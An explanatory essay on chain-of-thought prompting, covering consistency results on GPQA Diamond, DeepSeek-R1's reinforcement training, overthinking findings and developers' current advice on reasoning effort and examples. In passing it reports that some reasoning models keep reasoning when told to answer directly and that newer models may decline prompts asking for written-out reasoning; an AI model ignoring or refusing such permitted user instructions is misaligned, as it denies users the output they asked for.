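Most experiments report only average accuracy. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues also measured how consistently models answered. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times per prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly without explanation or thinking, and another told it to "think step by step".

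Besides average accuracy, the researchers counted the questions that a model answered correctly in at least 51% (13), at least 90% (23) or all of the 25 trials. The table shows the change in percentage points when the prompt asked for steps instead of a direct answer. The last three models are reasoning models.

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions right in all 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | Significant fall |
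| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.4 (not significant) | Significant fall |
| o4-mini | +3.1 | No significant change |
| o3-mini | +2.9 | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3 | −13.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had higher average accuracy when asked for steps, but the number of questions it always got right fell by 34. This can happen because the two scores are sensitive to changes on different questions. Suppose a model answering a ten-question test directly always gets four questions right and gets each of the other six right 10% of the time. Its average accuracy is 46%.

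Suppose that with steps, the model gets the four easy questions right 96% of the time and the six hard ones 40% of the time. Its average rises to 62.4%. But its chance of answering an easy question correctly all 25 times is now 0.96²⁵, or about 36%, so it will typically get only one or two of the ten questions right every time. A small loss of reliability on easy questions can therefore reduce the number of questions the model always gets right, even if it improves a lot on hard ones.

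Writing steps probably makes answers more variable because the model often chooses words with some randomness. A direct answer can depend on a single choice, and if the right letter has a probability close to 1, the model will nearly always pick it. A chain of thought involves hundreds of choices, and an unlucky one early can lead to a different answer. Self-consistency reduces this problem by taking a vote over several chains. In the example, a vote over 25 chains would almost always get the easy questions right, and might get many of the hard ones right too if the wrong answers were split among several options.

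The score that matters depends on how the model is used. Someone asking one hard question should care about average accuracy, while a company that runs the same check thousands of times may prefer a model that never fails on easy cases.

The gains in the table also depend on the direct prompt, which stopped ordinary models from writing steps they might have written anyway. In a third condition, Meincke and colleagues added no instruction about how to answer. Many of the models then wrote some steps without being asked, and asking these models for steps had little effect. So "think step by step" will add less than the table suggests for someone who questions a recent model without demanding an immediate answer.

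Asking for steps also made the ordinary models take 35% to 600% longer than they did to answer directly, adding 5 to 15 seconds per response. The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer, adding 10 to 20 seconds. The scores of o3-mini and o4-mini rose by an average equivalent to about six questions out of 198, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell.

### Training a model to write the steps

Asking a reasoning model for steps adds little because training has already made it write them. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such training method. The company started with a model that had learned to continue text, and used a fixed template to instruct it to reason first and then answer. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program rewarded each response for a correct final answer and, separately, for keeping to the format, but didn't judge the reasoning.

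The training method compares the 16 responses with one another. If r is a response's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose all 16 responses keep to the format and four are correct. Counting only the reward for correctness, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like the correct responses and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones, without anyone having to show it which steps to write.

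Over 10,400 rounds of this training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek called this version R1-Zero. DeepSeek also trained the released model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, because R1-Zero's text was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

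Demonstrations had produced the largest gains in 2022, but DeepSeek reports that few-shot prompting R1 "consistently degrades its performance". It recommends that users describe the problem and the output format without examples. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no figures or explanation for this. One possible reason is that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and reconsideration that R1 learned to use, a shortcoming the paper mentions when discussing training data. A short demonstration that omits them might lead R1 to do the same. R1 may also copy steps that don't fit the new question, as researchers have seen other reasoning models do.

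*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that as reasoning gets longer, accuracy often rises and then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for a marginal gain. Some continue to reason when told to answer directly. Some discard a correct answer given in the prompt and start reasoning again, so they might also discard a hint.

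*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that the effect of extended thinking depended on the question. It helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics. The paper's explanation is that more thinking lets a model correct an overly literal first reading, but can also lead it from a correct first answer to a wrong one. The comparison varied the amount of thinking rather than the prompt's instructions.

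*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* tested a change of procedure on questions about what people believe. The models often started from the answer options and tried to justify one of them. Having the model work out its own answer before matching it to the options made it better at resisting wrong ones. Limiting the length of the reasoning also helped. So even a model trained to reason can benefit from being given a procedure, if its default one is bad for the task.

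### What developers advise

The leading developers now treat the amount of thinking mainly as a setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests starting with medium reasoning effort and doesn't recommend asking for steps. It says that higher effort can help a model complete long tasks, including the final checks. Anthropic's newest Claude models also have an effort setting, and Google Cloud lets users choose a thinking level for Gemini. In 2022, the prompt was the usual way to get a model to reason at all. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had told users of its earlier o-series reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step".

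A sentence in the prompt may not override the model's thinking setting. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* reports that telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. The guide recommends asking for steps in the prompt only as a fallback when thinking is switched off. With several of the newest models, a prompt that asks for written-out reasoning in the response might be declined.

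The companies differ somewhat on whether to prescribe steps. Anthropic prefers general instructions, such as to think thoroughly, and says that a model's reasoning is often better than a plan written by a person. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* also recommends starting with general instructions, but suggests adding explicit steps if the first attempt fails. OpenAI's guide concentrates on specifying the outcome and which decisions need the user's input. All three suggest asking the model to check its work, although Anthropic warns that this makes Claude Opus 5 check too much.

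Unlike DeepSeek in 2025, Anthropic and Google still recommend examples. Anthropic suggests giving a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer, which amounts to a demonstration with a process hint. The advice may differ because the models differ, or because people now use examples as much for format and tone as for reasoning. The guides include no experiments that would settle this or show how much a given instruction improves accuracy, and Anthropic tells users to check its model-specific findings with their own tests.

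### Asking for steps or supplying what is missing

These results leave open whether hints help reasoning models. Asking for steps is different from supplying a relation or procedure that the model lacks. Meincke and colleagues tested only the effect of asking for steps, with an instruction that contained nothing about biology, physics or chemistry. Most of Sprague and colleagues' comparisons also test the effect of writing steps rather than of receiving new information.

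A reasoning model will trace the motion through the row of six gears without being asked, and it has already learned that touching gears turn in opposite directions, so neither hint from the first section should help much. But suppose gears three and four are connected by an uncrossed belt instead of touching, and the question doesn't mention it. Gears joined this way turn in the same direction, so the sixth gear turns clockwise instead of counterclockwise. The model can't discover the belt however long it reasons, but one sentence about it in the prompt would correct the answer.

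Reasoning alone also can't reveal a procedure that depends on a convention, such as a company's rounding rule or an examiner's choice among several defensible definitions. In other cases, a model may know a suitable procedure but not use it, as with the license plates. A hint could then help even though it contains no new facts.

An experiment could separate the two questions by testing a hint with reasoning switched off and then on, using the same model and test items. If the hint helps only with reasoning off, it probably supplies something the model can work out by itself when it reasons. If the gain remains with reasoning on, the hint supplies something that longer reasoning doesn't. The items would have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement in both conditions, and the test would need a false hint as a control.
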